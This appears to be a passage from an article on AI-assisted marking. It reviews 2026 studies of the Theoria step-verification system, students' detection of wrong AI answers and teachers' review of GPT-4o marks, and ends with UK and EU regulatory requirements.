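A marker that may decline can be right more often about the solutions it does pass. *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, July 2026) applies this idea to reasoning that is too informal for Lean. One model proposes an answer and another rewrites it as a series of states, each listing what the argument has established so far. Every change from one state to the next needs a stated justification: a calculation, a citation of a known result, or a fact given in the problem. Other models then judge each change separately. If every change passes, Theoria certifies the answer. Otherwise it attempts a repair and,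 if that fails, declines to certify the answer.

In this format, the false assumption that the sideways parts of the electric field cancel would need its own line and a justification. A judge could still wrongly accept it, but a correct integral would no longer conceal the assumption.

Saldivar and Slivinski tested this on 95 proofs, each with one planted error. Theoria's judges caught 29 of 32 hidden assumptions, while the same model reading the proof as a whole caught 20. Each caught 19 of 20 arithmetic errors. Splitting a solution into steps therefore seems to help most with finding hidden assumptions, and less with finding visible errors.

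Theoria's main test used 185 expert-level questions and mostly frontier models. In a second study, *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) ran Theoria on smaller open models in November. The table gives the share of first answers that were right, the share of attempts that Theoria left uncertified, and the share of certified answers that matched the answer key. The last three rows use the study's strongest setup.

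| Questions | First answers right | Left uncertified | Certified answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions, July study | 83.8% | 43.2% | 91.4% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 56.3% | 65.0% | 87.6% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 48.9% | 78.9% | 94.7% |
| MATH-500 subset | 96.7% | 13.3% | 98.5% |

The AIME figure is based on only 19 certified answers. In the July study, asking a strong model how confident it was and keeping the 105 answers it rated highest gave slightly higher precision than Theoria's 105 certificates. Saldivar and Slivinski are too generous in counting all 105 certified answers as defensible. When four models reviewed the nine that disagreed with the answer key, they consistently favoured Theoria on two and the key on one, and left six unresolved.

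On GPQA, Theoria used an average of 44,761 output tokens and 71,628 input tokens per problem. A single attempt at solving a problem used 5,284 output tokens and 795 input tokens, so certification used about 19 times as many tokens in total. Gupta and colleagues also had a model answer each question eight times, which took about as many output tokens as Theoria, and kept an answer only if enough of the attempts gave it. At the same coverage, this method had 82.9% precision and Theoria had 87.6%, but a sample of 100 questions is too small to show that the difference is real.

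When Theoria declines to certify a solution, a student should not assume the solution is wrong, because declining is weak evidence of an error. In a diagnostic run on 100 problems, 88 finished, and 52 of those ended before any judge saw the argument, because the model had failed to put it into the required format. In the July study, the first model's answer was right on 58 of the 80 problems that Theoria declined.

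The certificates are less reliable than the answers and do not amount to proofs. An outside model reviewed all 105 certified GPQA arguments and disputed about a third of them, finding unsupported steps in 20 and incorrect steps in 14. It rejected 25 arguments that had reached the right answer. Some of its objections may be mistaken, because it saw only an abridged version of each argument and no person checked the objections.

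Both studies certified answers written by models. Marking a student's script would at least require removing the repair stage. Otherwise the system could fill a gap in the student's argument, certify the improved version and credit the student with it.

### Students as the last check

If a false comment gets past every other check, the student may still notice it. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four answers by GPT-5.1 to multiple-choice questions on mechanics and electromagnetism, two of them wrong and each with a short rationale. The students accepted a wrong answer in 6 of 76 judgements (7.9%) and rejected a right one in 16 of 76 (21.1%). Some of those who accepted a wrong answer were highly confident.

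The 7.9% is probably too low for learners whose own mistakes are marked "correct", though the survey didn't test that situation. The students were looking for errors in somebody else's work, on basic concepts from courses they had taken or were taking. A learner who has dropped a term already believes the line, and a "correct" mark gives them no prompt to look again. The paper also states at one point that the students were worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones, but its figures show the opposite.

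Students who used AI more often made fewer correct judgements (a rank correlation of −0.36). Deutsch and Oca describe this as worse detection of hallucinations, but the score covered all four solutions, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of right answers. Heavy users may have been more suspicious rather than more gullible, but four questions and 38 people are too few to tell.

### Teachers reviewing AI marks

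A teacher reviewing a chatbot's marks needs a settled view of what each script deserves. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (Tang, Ambrose and Cheng, 2026), four experienced instructors and GPT-4o marked 20 handwritten answers to a question about a stone thrown from a library roof. Using general criteria, the instructors gave one script 7, 5, 6 and 1 out of 18, and GPT-4o gave it 6. Three of the instructors would have accepted GPT-4o's mark or changed it only slightly, while the fourth would have thought it far too high.

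GPT-4o gave another script 18 out of 18, while the four instructors gave it between 11 and 16. Each instructor found something to deduct, so any of them would presumably have questioned GPT-4o's mark if they had marked the script first. It is harder to say whether they would have found the fault if they had seen GPT-4o's mark first. The instructors never saw GPT-4o's marks, so the study measures agreement between independent markers, not how well people catch AI errors.

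Large errors should be easier to catch. When Tang and colleagues added one full-mark example to the prompt, GPT-4o's average marks for one script fell to between 8.75 and 12.5 out of 20, depending on the settings. The instructors averaged 18 and hardly differed, so few reviewers would miss the gap. Smaller errors are harder to notice because they can fall within the range of marks that competent people give. The detailed checklist that made the instructors more consistent should also make those errors easier to see.

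Reviewers also need more than a numerical mark to review. In *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026), a study of software diagrams, models explained their decision on each criterion so that teaching assistants could assess it, and the models' marking also improved.

More than twenty reviewers at Irvine checked thousands of GPT-4.1-mini's calculus marks with the AI's output in view. They judged 10.7% of its evaluations incorrect, but nobody knows how many errors they overlooked. To find out, researchers would have to slip known false marks into a batch and count how many the reviewers corrected. Until then, it seems prudent for a teacher to mark at least a sample of scripts before looking at the chatbot's marks.

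### What the rules require

Yeadon and colleagues reported in September 2026 that, according to Ofqual, England's regulator of qualifications and examinations, using AI as the only means of awarding marks does not comply with current regulations. A human must therefore be involved in official marking, but AI could still assist or act as a second marker.

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, which adds legal duties but does not ban them. The Act does not provide a human marker for a student who pastes homework into a general-purpose chatbot at home and asks whether it is right.
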